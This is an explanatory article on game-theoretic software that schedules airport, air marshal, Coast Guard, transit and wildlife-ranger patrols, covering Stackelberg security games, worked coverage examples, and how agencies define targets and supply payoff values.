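# Setting the objectives of AI systems that schedule security patrols against adversaries

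## How a patrol-scheduling system turns an objective into a schedule

A patrol-scheduling system is a computer program that works out where guards should go and when. Since 2007, airport police, air marshals, the US Coast Guard, transit police and wildlife rangers have used or tried out such programs. The research group of Milind Tambe, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California and later at Harvard, developed the best-known ones. They use game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide.

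Each program has an objective, a quantity that it maximizes. It calculates this quantity from numbers the agency supplies: how bad an attack on each place would be, how good it would be to stop one, and what the attacker stands to gain. The agency also enters the number of officers, dogs or boats it has. The program then produces the timetable that scores highest on the objective.

Agencies want help with this because patrols are scarce. Los Angeles International Airport (LAX) handles 60 to 70 million passengers a year through eight terminals, and its police cannot watch every road and terminal at once. The US has thousands of air marshals for tens of thousands of flights a day. Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010) point out in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* that an attacker who observes a site for long enough can learn any regular pattern and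 plan around it. Varying the pattern by hand has limited effect because people are poor at producing random sequences. Before the LAX police had software, they rotated their road checkpoints with some random changes but never put one on the same road two days running, so anyone who saw a checkpoint on Monday knew that road would be clear on Tuesday.

A fair lottery would remove the pattern, but it would send as many patrols to a back road as to the busiest terminal. Weighting the lottery by the value of each place would send more patrols to the terminal, but it doesn't account for the attacker, who will look at the weights and go wherever they leave him the best prospect.

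### The game between defender and attacker

The standard model is a Stackelberg security game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described games of leaders and followers in 1934. The defender, the agency that schedules the patrols, moves first and commits to a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over possible patrol schedules. The attacker observes that distribution, but not which schedule will be used on the day, and then picks one target. A target is anything he can choose to attack, such as a terminal, a flight or a pier.

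Each target carries four payoffs. Jain and colleagues illustrate them with a target whose numbers are these:

| | Patrol covers the target | No patrol there |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | 5 | −20 |
| Attacker | −10 | 30 |

Coverage is the probability that a patrol protects the target at the time in question. Call the defender's payoff for an attack on a covered target the reward, and her payoff for an attack on an uncovered target the penalty. Then, for an attack on that target:

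*defender's expected payoff = coverage × reward + (1 − coverage) × penalty*

With coverage of one half, the defender in the table expects 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−20) = −7.5. The same formula with the attacker's payoffs gives him 10. If coverage rises to three quarters, the attacker expects 0 and the defender expects −1.25. The two sides' interests conflict, but one side's gain does not equal the other's loss. Jain and colleagues give a reason to expect this in practice, which is that an attacker whom the police catch may still get the publicity he wanted.

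The formula deliberately considers only which target is attacked and whether a patrol was there. If an attacker hits terminal 1, the loss is the same whether the dogs were at terminal 2 or terminal 3. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) adds to the formal definition the condition that extra coverage of a target must always help the defender and hurt the attacker.

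The basic model assumes a best-responding attacker, who works out his expected payoff at every target and attacks where it is highest. If several targets tie, by convention he picks the one the defender would prefer. The defender can usually bring this about by shifting her coverage very slightly. Her problem is then to find the coverage that gives her the highest payoff at the target he will choose in response. Some later systems instead assume an attacker who only usually picks the better target.

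Korzhyk and colleagues use a small abstract game to show why moving first can be an advantage. The leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and each cell lists the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players move at once, the leader will play *a*, which gives her one more than *b* whatever the follower does. The follower can see this, so he plays *c*, and the leader gets 1. If she instead commits publicly to tossing a coin between *a* and *b*, the follower expects 0.5 from either *c* or *d*. He breaks the tie in her favor by playing *d*, so she expects 2.5. She gains by committing to play *b* half the time, even though she would never play *b* if she could choose at the last moment.

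Committing to a strategy first gives the defender no advantage in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, because the best mixed strategy is the same whether or not the attacker sees it first. Korzhyk and colleagues note that the games in deployed systems are not zero-sum, so it matters whether the attacker can observe the strategy. They also studied sites like LAX, where each patrol covers one target at a time and the attacker strikes once. They proved that the best coverage against an attacker who watches is also a best response to one who doesn't, so the airport police lose nothing on this point by assuming surveillance.

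### Three targets and one patrol

In a small example, one patrol guards three targets, A, B and C. If the attacker strikes a target with no patrol, the defender loses 10 at A, 4 at B or 2 at C. An attack on the patrolled target causes no loss. The game is zero-sum, so the attacker gains what the defender loses. In the formula, every reward is 0 and the penalties are −10, −4 and −2. The expected loss from an attack on a target is therefore its value (10, 4 or 2) times the probability that it is uncovered.

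The three coverages are *a*, *b* and *c*. There is one patrol, so they sum to 1. The attacker will go to the target with the largest expected loss, and the defender wants to make that largest loss as small as possible.

Suppose for the moment that the patrol never visits C. If the expected loss at A were higher than at B, the defender could do better by moving some coverage from B to A, and the other way round. At the best split the two are equal:

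10(1 − *a*) = 4(1 − *b*), with *b* = 1 − *a*

10 − 10*a* = 4*a*

*a* = 10/14 = 5/7, and so *b* = 2/7

The expected loss at A is 10 × 2/7, or about 2.86, and at B it is 4 × 5/7, which is the same. At C, which has no coverage, it is 2.

C should stay unpatrolled because an attacker who can expect 2.86 at A or B has no reason to settle for 2 at C. Moving a tenth of the patrol's time from A to C would reduce the loss at C from 2 to 1.8, which doesn't help because he wasn't going there. It would also raise the loss at A from 2.86 to 3.86, so he would attack A. The losses at all three targets can't be made equal. For a common loss *L*, the coverages must be 1 − *L*/10, 1 − *L*/4 and 1 − *L*/2. They sum to 3 − 0.85*L*, which equals 1 when *L* = 2.35, but C would then need a coverage of about −0.18, and coverage can't be negative.

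The other ways of using the one patrol compare as follows.

| Plan | Coverage of A, B, C | Loss at A | Loss at B | Loss at C | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal coverage | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 6.67 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 6.67 |
| Always at A | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| In proportion to value | 5/8, 1/4, 1/8 | 3.75 | 3 | 1.75 | 3.75 |
| Best coverage | 5/7, 2/7, 0 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2 | 2.86 |

Equal coverage is the most random plan in the table and by far the worst. Even a guard who stands at A every day, in full view, does better. Randomness helps only when the probabilities are right, and those depend on the targets' values. Coverage in proportion to value comes closer to the right probabilities, but it assigns an eighth of the patrol to a target that needed no protection and leaves A as the weak spot.

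C is neglected because patrol time is scarce. With 1.3 patrols' worth of time, the defender can reduce the worst loss at A and B to 2, and beyond that point C becomes as tempting a target as the others. With two patrols, the best coverages are about 0.88 for A, 0.71 for B and 0.41 for C, and the worst loss is 1.18.

### From coverage to a day's schedule

In the example, the last step is a random draw. Each morning the program picks A with probability 5/7 or B with probability 2/7, and the patrol goes there. Over a year the patrol spends about five days in seven at A, but single weeks vary. In roughly one week out of eleven, the program picks A all seven days, and a supervisor who expected variety might well think it was stuck.

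With several patrols, the program has to draw a combination of places. A slide in Tambe (2022), in *Game Theory and Security*, gives an example for dog teams at LAX. At 8 a.m. the teams go to terminals 2, 5 and 6 with probability 0.17, to terminals 3, 5 and 7 with probability 0.33, and so on. The full list of combinations and their probabilities is the mixed strategy. The coverage of terminal 5 is the sum of the probabilities of all the combinations that include it.

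The lists quickly become unmanageable. Tambe counts about 10<sup>41</sup> combinations for twenty marshals and a thousand flights. The calculation is possible because, as described above, payoffs depend only on whether the attacked target had cover. Where patrols move freely, the program can therefore solve for one coverage figure per target and ignore the combinations. Air marshals, however, must fly legal tours that end in the city where they began, with time to change planes. For such cases the group wrote algorithms that start from a handful of schedules and add a new one only when it would improve the defender's payoff. The program then needs only about a thousand schedules instead of 10<sup>41</sup>. Jain and colleagues reported solving games with thousands of flights and hundreds of marshals in less than 15 minutes.

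At LAX, the scheduling program ran on a computer with no network connection. Officers typed in how many dog teams or checkpoints they had and for which days. The program built a separate game for each time slot, using payoffs from formulas supplied by security experts. It then solved each game and drew a schedule at random from the solutions. It displayed the schedule as a spreadsheet with a row for each hour and a column for each terminal, which officers could accept or change.

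### Six systems and where they stand

The table lists the systems that recur in later sections. "Deployed" means that an agency routinely used the system to schedule real patrols.

| System | User | Year | What it schedules | Attacker | Furthest stage on public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | Los Angeles airport police | 2007 | Road checkpoints and dog patrols | Terrorists and other criminals | Deployed |
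| IRIS | US Federal Air Marshal Service | 2009 | Marshals on international flights | Terrorists | Piloted, then deployed |
| GUARDS | US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) | Tests from 2009 | Security activities around airports | Terrorists | Tested |
| PROTECT | US Coast Guard | 2011 | Boat patrols of ports and ferries | Terrorists | Deployed |
| TRUSTS | Transit police, Los Angeles Metro | Early 2010s | Patrols on trains | Mainly fare evaders | Tested |
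| PAWS | Wildlife rangers in Africa, Asia and Central America | Field tests in the 2010s | Ranger patrols | Poachers | Field-tested, then released in ranger software |

Evidence that these systems are still running is thin, and much of it comes from the people who built them.

ARMOR has the fullest early record. Pita, Jain and colleagues report in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* that the airport began using it for checkpoints in August 2007 and for dog patrols that November, and that a six-month trial ended in February 2008. By January 2009, officers at the checkpoints it scheduled had inspected 285,589 vehicles. In the 2016 Route Fifty article *Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security*, Tambe said that all the group's applications were still in use and that ARMOR had moved to Armorway, a company run by his former students. No later public source confirms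 that the airport still uses it.

Evidence that the air marshals used IRIS also comes from outside the research group. The marshals began a pilot in October 2009, and a footnote in *Federal Air Marshal Service* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, states that the service used the program to randomise its international coverage. According to the report, officials met every quarter to decide what share of flights to cover into each country and airport, chose flights, and then ran the proposed flights through the program to remove any predictability. That looks like a smaller job than the one Jain and colleagues describe, in which the program weighs a value for every flight, but GAO's public account is too brief to be sure. In March 2018 the service adopted a new concept of operations, which increased the number of flights that marshals board because of a particular passenger,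 according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2020). The service often learns of these flights a few days ahead at most. Tambe's 2022 slides list a starting year for IRIS but no end year, and whether the service still uses it is not public.

PROTECT is the only system with a stated end year. *PROTECT*, by An, Shieh and colleagues, describes the system's deployment in the port of Boston. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Resource Allocation Modeling Through Game Theory* (2012) reports that it was being developed and tested in New York, and according to Tambe, it was in use in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and Houston by 2016. The Coast Guard, which oversees 361 ports, had planned to release it across the whole service. Tambe's 2022 slides date the system to "2011-2017" but give no reason for its end, and no public Coast Guard document seems to supply one. One lesson he lists from the earlier projects is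 that the group should have set an end date but did not.

No public record shows that GUARDS or TRUSTS went from testing into regular use. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues reported in *Security Applications* at the end of 2009 that a first version of GUARDS was on trial at the Pittsburgh and Los Angeles airports. The TSA was considering it for more than 400 airports, but Tambe's 2022 account of his group's security work does not mention it. TRUSTS scheduled 90 officers on Los Angeles trains in one exercise and was used for 21 days of patrols in another.

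PAWS is the most likely of these systems to be in use today, and it differs most from the others. It learns from rangers' years of records of where they found snares to predict where poachers, whom Tambe describes as not fully strategic, are likely to strike next. Mongabay's *Where to patrol next* (2020) reported that, after field tests in Uganda and Cambodia, the developers built PAWS into an update of SMART, the patrol-recording software that many parks already had. SMART has also described a field test in a Belizean reserve, where PAWS predicts hotspots on a grid of one-kilometre squares. Tambe's slides mention 800 national parks, but this is best read as the reach of SMART, since parks can have PAWS in their software without using it. Mongabay's *Flagship conservation platforms SMART and EarthRanger join forces in new tech partnership* (2026) reports that conservation groups began this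 year to combine SMART and its main counterpart into a single system, SERCA. Public sources don't show whether SERCA will include PAWS.

### What "optimal" means here

Pita and colleagues, who designed ARMOR, wrote that it guarantees the best use of a fixed number of officers and dogs, "assuming the rewards are accurately modeled", but does not provide perfect security. The rewards here are all the payoffs, including the attacker's.

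The condition matters a lot because the solver cannot test it. Suppose an attack on C in the three-target example would really cause a loss of 6, but someone entered 2. The program still returns 5/7, 2/7 and 0, with correct arithmetic and no sign of an error. An attacker who knows C's real value finds it unguarded every day and inflicts a loss of 6, more than twice the worst loss the defender thought she had accepted.

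The same condition applies to the simulations in the early papers. Jain and colleagues compared ARMOR's dog patrols with a plan that spread the dogs evenly at random over the terminals. With six dogs, the even plan scored −1.47 on average over four games. ARMOR's coverage scored 1.11 with three dogs and 4.41 with six. ARMOR therefore did better with half as many dogs, which repeats the three-target result at the scale of an airport. But the researchers scored both plans with the payoffs from ARMOR's model, against an attacker who behaved exactly as that model specified. The comparison is good evidence that the solver finds the right coverage for the payoffs it is given, but it doesn't show whether those payoffs were right for LAX.

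## Deciding what counts as a target, an attack and a defence

A security game contains a list of targets, a list of ways to attack them and a list of things the defender can do. The program searches for the best coverage within those lists, so whoever writes them settles part of the objective before anyone enters a payoff. At LAX the lists were short, because there are few terminals and a dog team is either in one or somewhere else. The work of air marshals, airport security staff and Coast Guard crews is harder to list. For all three, the designers considered or tried a simple version first and gave it up.

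### Single flights and whole tours

Air marshals can fly only legal tours that bring them home. One way to build this rule into the game is to make every legal tour a target, which Tsai, Rathi and colleagues call reasonable in *IRIS* (2009) before showing why it fails. The defender chooses which tours to protect and the attacker chooses which tour to attack, so the program produces only schedules that marshals can fly.

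In their example, flights A and B have medium value, C has a very high value and D a very low one. The only legal tours are A with B and C with D, and both tours have the same total value. If the program treats tours as targets, it therefore protects each tour half the time. But an attacker needs to choose only a single flight, and because all four are equally protected, he picks C, the most valuable.

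The paper gives no figures for this case, so the ones here are invented to show the size of the mistake. The four flights are worth 5, 5, 9 and 1, and there is one marshal. As in the three-target example, the defender loses a flight's value if the attacker strikes it with no marshal aboard.

| Flight | Value | Coverage, tours as targets | Expected loss | Coverage, flights as targets | Expected loss |
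|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1/2 | 2.5 | 5/14 | 3.21 |
| B | 5 | 1/2 | 2.5 | 5/14 | 3.21 |
| C | 9 | 1/2 | 4.5 | 9/14 | 3.21 |
| D | 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 9/14 | 0.36 |

When the targets are single flights, the marshal flies the C/D tour nine days in fourteen, and the worst loss falls from 4.5 to 3.21. Flight D now has far more cover than A or B because whoever guards C also has to fly D.

The opposite mistake is to ignore the tours. If the marshal could board any two flights he liked, the best plan would leave D uncovered, cover C on 78% of days and A and B on 61% each, and reduce the worst loss to 1.96, which no legal schedule achieves.

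IRIS avoids both mistakes by keeping two separate lists. The program first lists every tour a marshal could legally fly as the defender's options, and it lists single flights as the attacker's. A table records which flights each tour includes, so that the program can add up each flight's coverage from the tours. Tsai and colleagues tested IRIS on one week of real flights between the US and an unnamed region, with 2,571 flights on the attacker's list and 2,416 tours on the defender's.

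### Attacks that avoid the defence

Listing the possible attacks was the hard part for the TSA. An airport has many areas, such as ticketing halls, waiting areas and cargo stores, and staff can do different things in each, such as patrolling the perimeter or screening cargo or employees. The attacker might bring a gun, a suitcase bomb, a vehicle bomb or a chemical weapon. Pita, Tambe and colleagues decided in *GUARDS* (2011) that listing every threat at every airport was impractical.

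Giving each area only one generic attack makes the choice of security activities there predictable. In this model, the attack becomes less likely to succeed as staff carry out more activities in the area, which captures the benefit of extra staff. But the activities differ only in effectiveness, so the program always chooses the most effective one first, then the next most effective, and so on. Suppose an area has passenger screening, luggage screening and perimeter patrols, but staff for only one of them. If passenger screening works best, the program will choose it every day, and an attacker who notices can put a bomb in a suitcase or come over the fence.

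Pita and colleagues replaced the generic attack with what they call a security circumvention game. The program builds the list of attacks from the list of defences, so nobody has to list weapons. For each area, it creates a plain attack and others that each avoid a particular set of activities. An area with three activities has eight possible attacks, from one that avoids nothing to one that avoids all three. Each activity avoided reduces the attacker's payoff, because a more elaborate attack takes more time and resources.

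Their small example has two areas with two activities each. The defender has two teams, each of which can carry out one activity, and the attacker can avoid at most one activity. Each cell gives the defender's payoff and then the attacker's.

| | Area 1, plain attack | Area 1, avoiding one activity | Area 2, plain attack | Area 2, avoiding one activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both teams in area 1 | 2, −1 | 4, −3 | −20, 10 | −17, 7 |
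| One team in each area | 2, −1 | −2, 0 | 5, −5 | −4.5, −0.5 |
| Both teams in area 2 | −10, 5 | −8, 3 | 5, −5 | 8, −8 |

(The printed table has −5 as the attacker's payoff in the last cell of the middle row. This must be a slip, since the cell averages 7 and −8.)

Avoiding an activity reduces the attacker's payoff by 2 in area 1 and by 3 in area 2. For instance, a plain attack on an empty area 1 earns him 5, and one that avoids an activity earns him 3. The defender's loss shrinks by the same amount, which rests on the debatable assumption that a more elaborate attack does less damage. The entry "−2, 0" is the average of two equally likely outcomes. The defender has one team in area 1 and picks one of the two activities at random, while the attacker has prepared to avoid one of them. If he has guessed right, the attack succeeds, and the defender gets −8 and the attacker 3. Otherwise the team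 catches him, and the defender gets 4 and the attacker −3.

If the example left out the extra attacks, one team in each area would stop all the plain ones, and the defender would expect a payoff of 2. That model doesn't distinguish between the two activities in an area, so the team might as well do the same one every day. An attacker who had watched for a while would then go to area 2, avoid that activity and succeed every time, and the defender would lose 17. Tossing a coin to choose the activity each day improves her payoff to −2. The best mixed strategy also varies the number of teams in each area. It puts one in each on two days out of three, both in area 1 on 19% of days and both in area 2 on the remaining 14%, which gives her an expected payoff of about 0.29.

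To test the idea on larger games, Pita and colleagues generated 20 at random, each with 10 areas, three activities per area, payoffs between 1 and 50, and penalties for avoidance between 1 and 5. They gave the defender from one to ten teams and compared three plans: spreading the teams evenly at random over the areas, solving the game with one generic attack per area, and solving the full circumvention game. The generic-attack plan beat the even spread, but only the circumvention plan ever earned the defender a positive average reward.

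As in the ARMOR comparison, the researchers scored the plans against their own model's attacker, here one who can avoid activities, so the circumvention plan was bound to come first. The simulation does measure how much the defender loses by using the generic attack model if real attackers behave this way. That loss depends on the penalty for avoiding an activity being small, and here it was at most 5, against payoffs of up to 50. If the penalty were very large, attackers would seldom avoid activities and the generic model would be nearly right.

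The richer list also made the game harder to solve. With five teams and ten areas, the defender has 142,506 possible combinations of activities. The full version ran out of memory beyond four areas. The researchers then grouped activities in the same area that were equally hard to avoid, and solved the ten-area games in about a second. The drawback is that the program treats the activities in a group as interchangeable.

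### Patrol areas and levels of effort

In the Coast Guard's Boston patrols, the difficulty was defining the defender's options. The first version of PROTECT listed every potential target in the port separately and let a boat go from any one to almost any other. This allowed the most flexible routes, but An and colleagues report three problems. Someone would have had to work out the travel time between hundreds of pairs of targets. The model did not account for a crew often being able to watch several targets at once. It also came across as micromanaging the crews, since it specified which pier or tank to visit and in what order.

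The designers therefore grouped nearby targets into patrol areas. The trade publication Defense Media Network describes a "game board" of nine areas, based on clusters of infrastructure and the layout of the port. A patrol became a round trip from the base through neighboring areas, within a time limit. The attacker still chose a single target, because he had no reason to attack an area as a whole. As in IRIS, the defender chose from a coarser list than the attacker did.

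Patrol areas raised the question of what a crew should do on arrival. The basic model counts a fuel terminal as "covered" whether a boat sails past it or spends half an hour inspecting it. The Coast Guard drew up a set of activities of different lengths, the shortest of which is passing through the area. *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard* (An, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2013) includes a sample schedule with three activities, labeled A, B and C. On the first day, the boat leaves at 3 p.m., does A in the base area, C in area 5, A in areas 6 and 8 and B in area 9, and then returns the way it came.

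An activity's effectiveness is the probability that it stops an attack on a target in that area. Longer activities are more effective. The defender's payoff for an attack on a target follows the same formula as before, with effectiveness in place of coverage. In An and colleagues' example, the reward is 150, the penalty is −50 and the activity's effectiveness is 0.5, so the payoff is 0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × (−50) = 50. In the basic model, the payoff for the same visit would be 150. If the patrol doesn't include the target, the effectiveness is 0 and the payoff is the full penalty. Coverage now depends on both how often crews patrol and how effective their activities are. For example, a patrol that runs on half of all days with an effectiveness of 0.5 gives its targets a coverage of 0.25.

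The longer a crew stays in one area, the less time it has for others. Part of the paper's example shows this trade-off. Targets 1 and 2 are in area 1, target 3 is in area 2 and target 4 is in area 3. The numbers are the defender's payoffs.

| Patrol | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short activity in areas 1 and 2 | 50 | 30 | 15 | −20 |
| Long activity in area 1, short in area 2 | 100 | 60 | 15 | −20 |
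| Short activity in areas 1, 2 and 3 | 50 | 30 | 15 | 10 |

The program discards the top patrol, since the one below it is at least as good everywhere. If the defender can choose only between the other two and faces a best-responding attacker, she should use the bottom one every day. The long activity doubles her payoff at targets 1 and 2, but the attacker would attack target 4, and every day without a visit to area 3 makes that attack more attractive.

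An and colleagues say that drawing up the new list also led the Coast Guard to reconsider why crews took certain actions and whether those actions were enough, and to write new tactics and procedures for these patrols.

### What the lists left out

Leaving a target off the list has the same effect as giving it a value of zero. If the defender in the three-target example has two patrols and nobody lists C, the program will station one patrol permanently at A and the other at B, and report an expected loss of zero. An attacker who goes to C will then inflict a loss of 2 every time, compared with a worst loss of 1.18 under the best plan. Leaving out an attack does similar damage. In the GUARDS example, the defender's predicted payoff was 2 when only plain attacks were listed, but an attacker who could avoid one activity inflicted a loss of 17.

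The air marshals' program, IRIS, is unlikely to omit a target entirely because it takes its flights from an existing database. But it models an attacker who chooses only one flight, although the paper opens with the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which hijackers seized four airliners. The objective therefore does not include any extra harm from attacking several flights at once.

With GUARDS, staff at each airport entered their own areas, so it was easier to overlook something. The TSA supplied a standard list of activities, and airports could add to it. Because the program builds its attacks from these activities, a shooting and a bombing that would avoid the same checks count as one attack with one payoff, however different the casualties.

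PROTECT also leaves out attackers who coordinate several strikes or watch the boats in real time, and any mix of different defensive resources, all of which An and colleagues deferred to later work. Someone on the quay who sees the patrol leave knows more than the attacker in the model, who knows only the probabilities. The model also does not account for time of day or the order of activities. It treats two patrols as equal if they include the same activities in the same areas in a different order, and it picks the starting hour at random, with every hour of the day equally likely. A ferry is therefore worth the same at rush hour as when it is nearly empty. *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Spatio-Temporal Security Games* (2017) instead defines an attack as a target and a time, so that a ferry's value can change with the number of people aboard.

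Some omissions waste patrols rather than leave gaps in coverage. Route Fifty reported that a version of the Coast Guard software for finding illegal fishing in the Gulf of Mexico had no weather data. It could therefore send crews out on days when the fishing boats were likely to stay in port. Early plans for wildlife patrols also ignored terrain.

Testing the model's sensitivity to errors won't reveal a target or attack that the model leaves out. In *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond*, Shieh, An and colleagues (2012) added random errors to the attacker's payoffs and observations and to the crews' execution of the plan, then checked how far the defender's results fell. All of these errors affect targets already in the game. An agency needs people who think about the port as an attacker would to find attacks that nobody has listed. The Coast Guard had a mock attacker team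 in Boston whose job included screening possible attacks, and its advice led to changes in PROTECT.

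## Getting target values from an agency

Once an agency has listed its targets, the standard game requires four payoffs for each one. No database holds these payoffs, so they have to come from police officers, schedulers and port specialists. Few of these people have ever had to say how much worse an attack on one terminal would be than an attack on another, or how a terrorist would compare the two. Elicitation is the procedure that turns their judgments into payoffs.

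The designers of the four counterterrorism systems each went about it differently, largely because the number of targets and users differed so much.

| System | Who supplied the judgments | What they supplied | Checks and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | Airport police experts | Payoffs for each target and type of attacker | None described |
| IRIS | Air marshal staff | Scores for features that many flights share | Staff could edit any flight's value by hand |
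| GUARDS | Staff at each airport | Answers to set questions about each area | Headquarters controlled the method |
| PROTECT | Risk analysts under contract | Values for each target in the port | The Coast Guard had the final say |

### Direct entry at LAX

ARMOR had so few targets that the police could give the payoffs directly. According to Tsai and colleagues, experts specified four payoffs for each of ten targets, or 40 in all. The total grew because the police faced several types of attacker. Pita and colleagues, in their paper on ARMOR, mention terrorists, drug smugglers and petty criminals, and report that the police set four types as the minimum, though the real number is secret. If each of the four types has its own payoffs at every target, the experts must supply 160 payoffs.

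The police also had to estimate how likely each type was. Pita and colleagues give the example of a 20% chance of a hard-core, well-financed attacker and an 80% chance of an amateur. The program works out which target each type would choose under a given coverage, and its objective is the weighted average:

*0.2 × police payoff against the hard-core attacker + 0.8 × police payoff against the amateur*

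A rough estimate of the split between attacker types may be enough. In a test with two attacker types and two checkpoints, the best coverage stayed the same as the probability of one type went from 10% to 90%, and changed only near the extremes. But the test used a single set of payoffs, and the best coverage could be more sensitive to the split with others.

Pita and colleagues list three considerations behind the payoffs for a road checkpoint. The first is the chance that officers will catch the attacker. Heavy traffic makes this harder, so a checkpoint on a busy road is worth less to the police than one on a quiet road. The program read traffic volumes from a file, so the values could change with the time of day. The second is the damage an attacker could do by coming in on that road, since some roads lead to more valuable targets than others. The third is the attacker's capability. A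 well-financed group could do far more damage than an amateur, so the police receive a lower payoff for missing one.

An attacker may gain publicity even if the police catch him, which can raise the coverage a target needs. At the target described earlier, the attacker gains 30 if there is no patrol and loses 10 if there is one. ARMOR's checkpoint game also lets him stay at home, which we count as 0. Coverage of 75% is then enough to reduce the expected value of attacking to 0. If publicity were worth 5 to him even when caught, he would lose only 5, and the police would need coverage of 30/35, or about 86%.

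Traffic counts can help estimate the chance of catching someone, and engineers can estimate damage. The value of publicity to a captured terrorist is much closer to a guess, and in this example it takes up another tenth of a patrol's time.

### Scores and a formula for flights

Asking the air marshals for every payoff would not have worked. The 2,571 flights in Tsai and colleagues' test week would have needed 10,284 payoffs. Staff would have had to enter them again for each new schedule, with many chances to mistype one.

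However, many flights share features, and hundreds leave from the same airport or land in the same city. Staff therefore score the features, and IRIS uses a formula to combine the scores that apply to each flight into its payoffs. The features include the number of passengers, the flight path and the cities at either end. The method follows a standard way of estimating terrorism risk that separates threat (how likely an attack is), vulnerability (how likely it is to succeed) and consequence (how much harm it would do). In a restricted test on real data, staff had to enter 114 values, a number that does not depend on how many flights there are.

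Tsai and colleagues don't print the formula, so this example is invented. Staff score two foreign airports, P and Q, each for threat and vulnerability. They also score two US cities, X and Y, for the harm a crash could do on the ground, giving X a 3 and Y a 1. The consequence of an attack on a flight is the number of passengers, in hundreds, plus the city's score. The flight's value is threat × vulnerability × consequence.

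| Flight | Passengers | Threat | Vulnerability | Consequence | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P to X | 300 | 4 | 2 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 48 |
| P to Y | 300 | 4 | 2 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 32 |
| Q to X | 100 | 2 | 3 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 24 |
| Q to Y | 100 | 2 | 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 12 |

Staff entered six scores, and the passenger numbers came from the flight database. Another hundred flights on these routes would need no more scores. If new intelligence raises the threat at P from 4 to 5, changing that one score brings the values of the first two flights to 60 and 40. A typing mistake in a score would also affect every flight that uses it.

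Multiplying the three scores is also a choice, though it is easy to overlook. Adding them instead would leave the flights in the same order but change the schedule. The table shows the best coverage with one marshal who can board any one flight, with losses counted as in the earlier flight example.

| Flight | Value, scores multiplied | Coverage | Value, scores added | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
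| P to X | 48 | 56% | 12 | 43% |
| P to Y | 32 | 33% | 10 | 31% |
| Q to X | 24 | 11% | 9 | 24% |
| Q to Y | 12 | 0% | 7 | 2% |

The flight from Q to X gets more than twice as much cover when the scores are added. An expert who checked only whether the flights were in a sensible order would accept both formulas. To choose between them, someone has to ask whether an attack on the first flight would be four times as bad as one on the last, or less than twice as bad.

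IRIS lets staff bypass the formula and edit a flight's value by hand, because no formula covers everything. If a head of state were on the small plane from Q to Y, the six scores would not reflect it, but a scheduler could enter a higher value for that flight alone. Staff can also save a complete set of inputs, such as one for a period of heightened risk, and reload it when a similar situation arises. Tsai and colleagues add that the saved files record how staff produced each schedule, so that someone can be held accountable for it.

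The published tests provide little evidence about whether the formula produced good values. Tsai and colleagues used real flights in their timing experiments but random numbers for the other inputs.

### Set questions for 400 airports

The designers of ARMOR and IRIS could meet with the people who would use the program. The TSA intended GUARDS for more than 400 airports, so its designers couldn't do the same. Headquarters couldn't assign a value to every area of every airport itself, because airports differ too much. It also didn't want each airport to invent its own method, because it had to maintain a common standard of security.

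Pita and colleagues, in their paper on GUARDS, describe a compromise in two phases. In the first, the researchers met experts at headquarters and agreed on what all airports have in common, such as the definitions of areas and security activities, and on what an airport could change. In the second, each airport enters its own areas and answers questions about each one, such as how many people an attack there might kill and whether the area has access control. The questions come from a risk evaluation process that the TSA had developed, and a formula turns the answers into payoffs for the defender and the attacker.

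This splits the work sensibly. Local staff can say whether a door has a lock and how crowded a hall gets without knowing any game theory. The formula sets how much a death counts against other kinds of harm, which is a policy choice that staff at 400 airports shouldn't each make for themselves. Headquarters staff can also check an answer about access control more easily than a rating of 7 out of 10.

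The drawback is that anything the questions leave out has no effect on the payoffs. Suppose a waiting area fills up once a week with passengers for a flight that extremists have threatened. If no question asks about threats to particular flights, staff who know about the threat have nowhere to enter it. IRIS allows payoffs to be corrected by hand, but Pita and colleagues don't describe any way to do this. They call the balance between customization and standardization an important trade-off, to be settled with headquarters in the first phase.

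Their closing lessons include a warning about asking for payoffs directly. Suppose an agency has five areas and rates an attack on each from −10 to 10. Its staff may say that a successful attack would be −10 for them and 10 for the attacker in every area, because any successful attack on an airport is a disaster and nobody wants to be on record saying otherwise. But the program needs the differences between areas, and these ratings contain none.

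If every target had the same payoffs, the program would spread its teams evenly. If staff rated all three targets in the earlier example at 10, the program would therefore cover them equally. That was the worst plan in the comparison, but the program would output it as the optimal one.

Pita and colleagues recommend showing users how their inputs affect the output. Someone who sees that a storeroom gets as many teams as the main ticket hall because the two have equal ratings will probably want to revise the ratings. GUARDS could display how its best plan divided staff among the areas. But an early version cut off the decimals, so the shares seemed to total less than 100%, and users concluded that the program was leaving some staff idle.

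They also advise against asking the agency for too much information. Entering payoffs directly into the full game could take thousands of inputs. With GUARDS, airport staff instead enter basic facts they have on hand, and the system generates the rest.

### Outside analysts in Boston

An and colleagues report that, for PROTECT, an outside company of risk analysts worked under contract to assign a value to each target in the port of Boston. The analysts considered economic damage, injuries and loss of life, among other things. Shieh and colleagues add that the Coast Guard determines the actual payoffs. In the Boston data, the defender's payoffs ranged from −10 to 5.

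The designers had made the game zero-sum, unlike those in their earlier systems, so the attacker's payoffs ranged from −5 to 10. An and colleagues say they did this for simplicity, as a first step. A zero-sum game takes less work to set up because it needs two numbers per target instead of four, and no one has to find out how the attacker's view of each outcome differs from the defender's. The Coast Guard planned to relax the assumption later.

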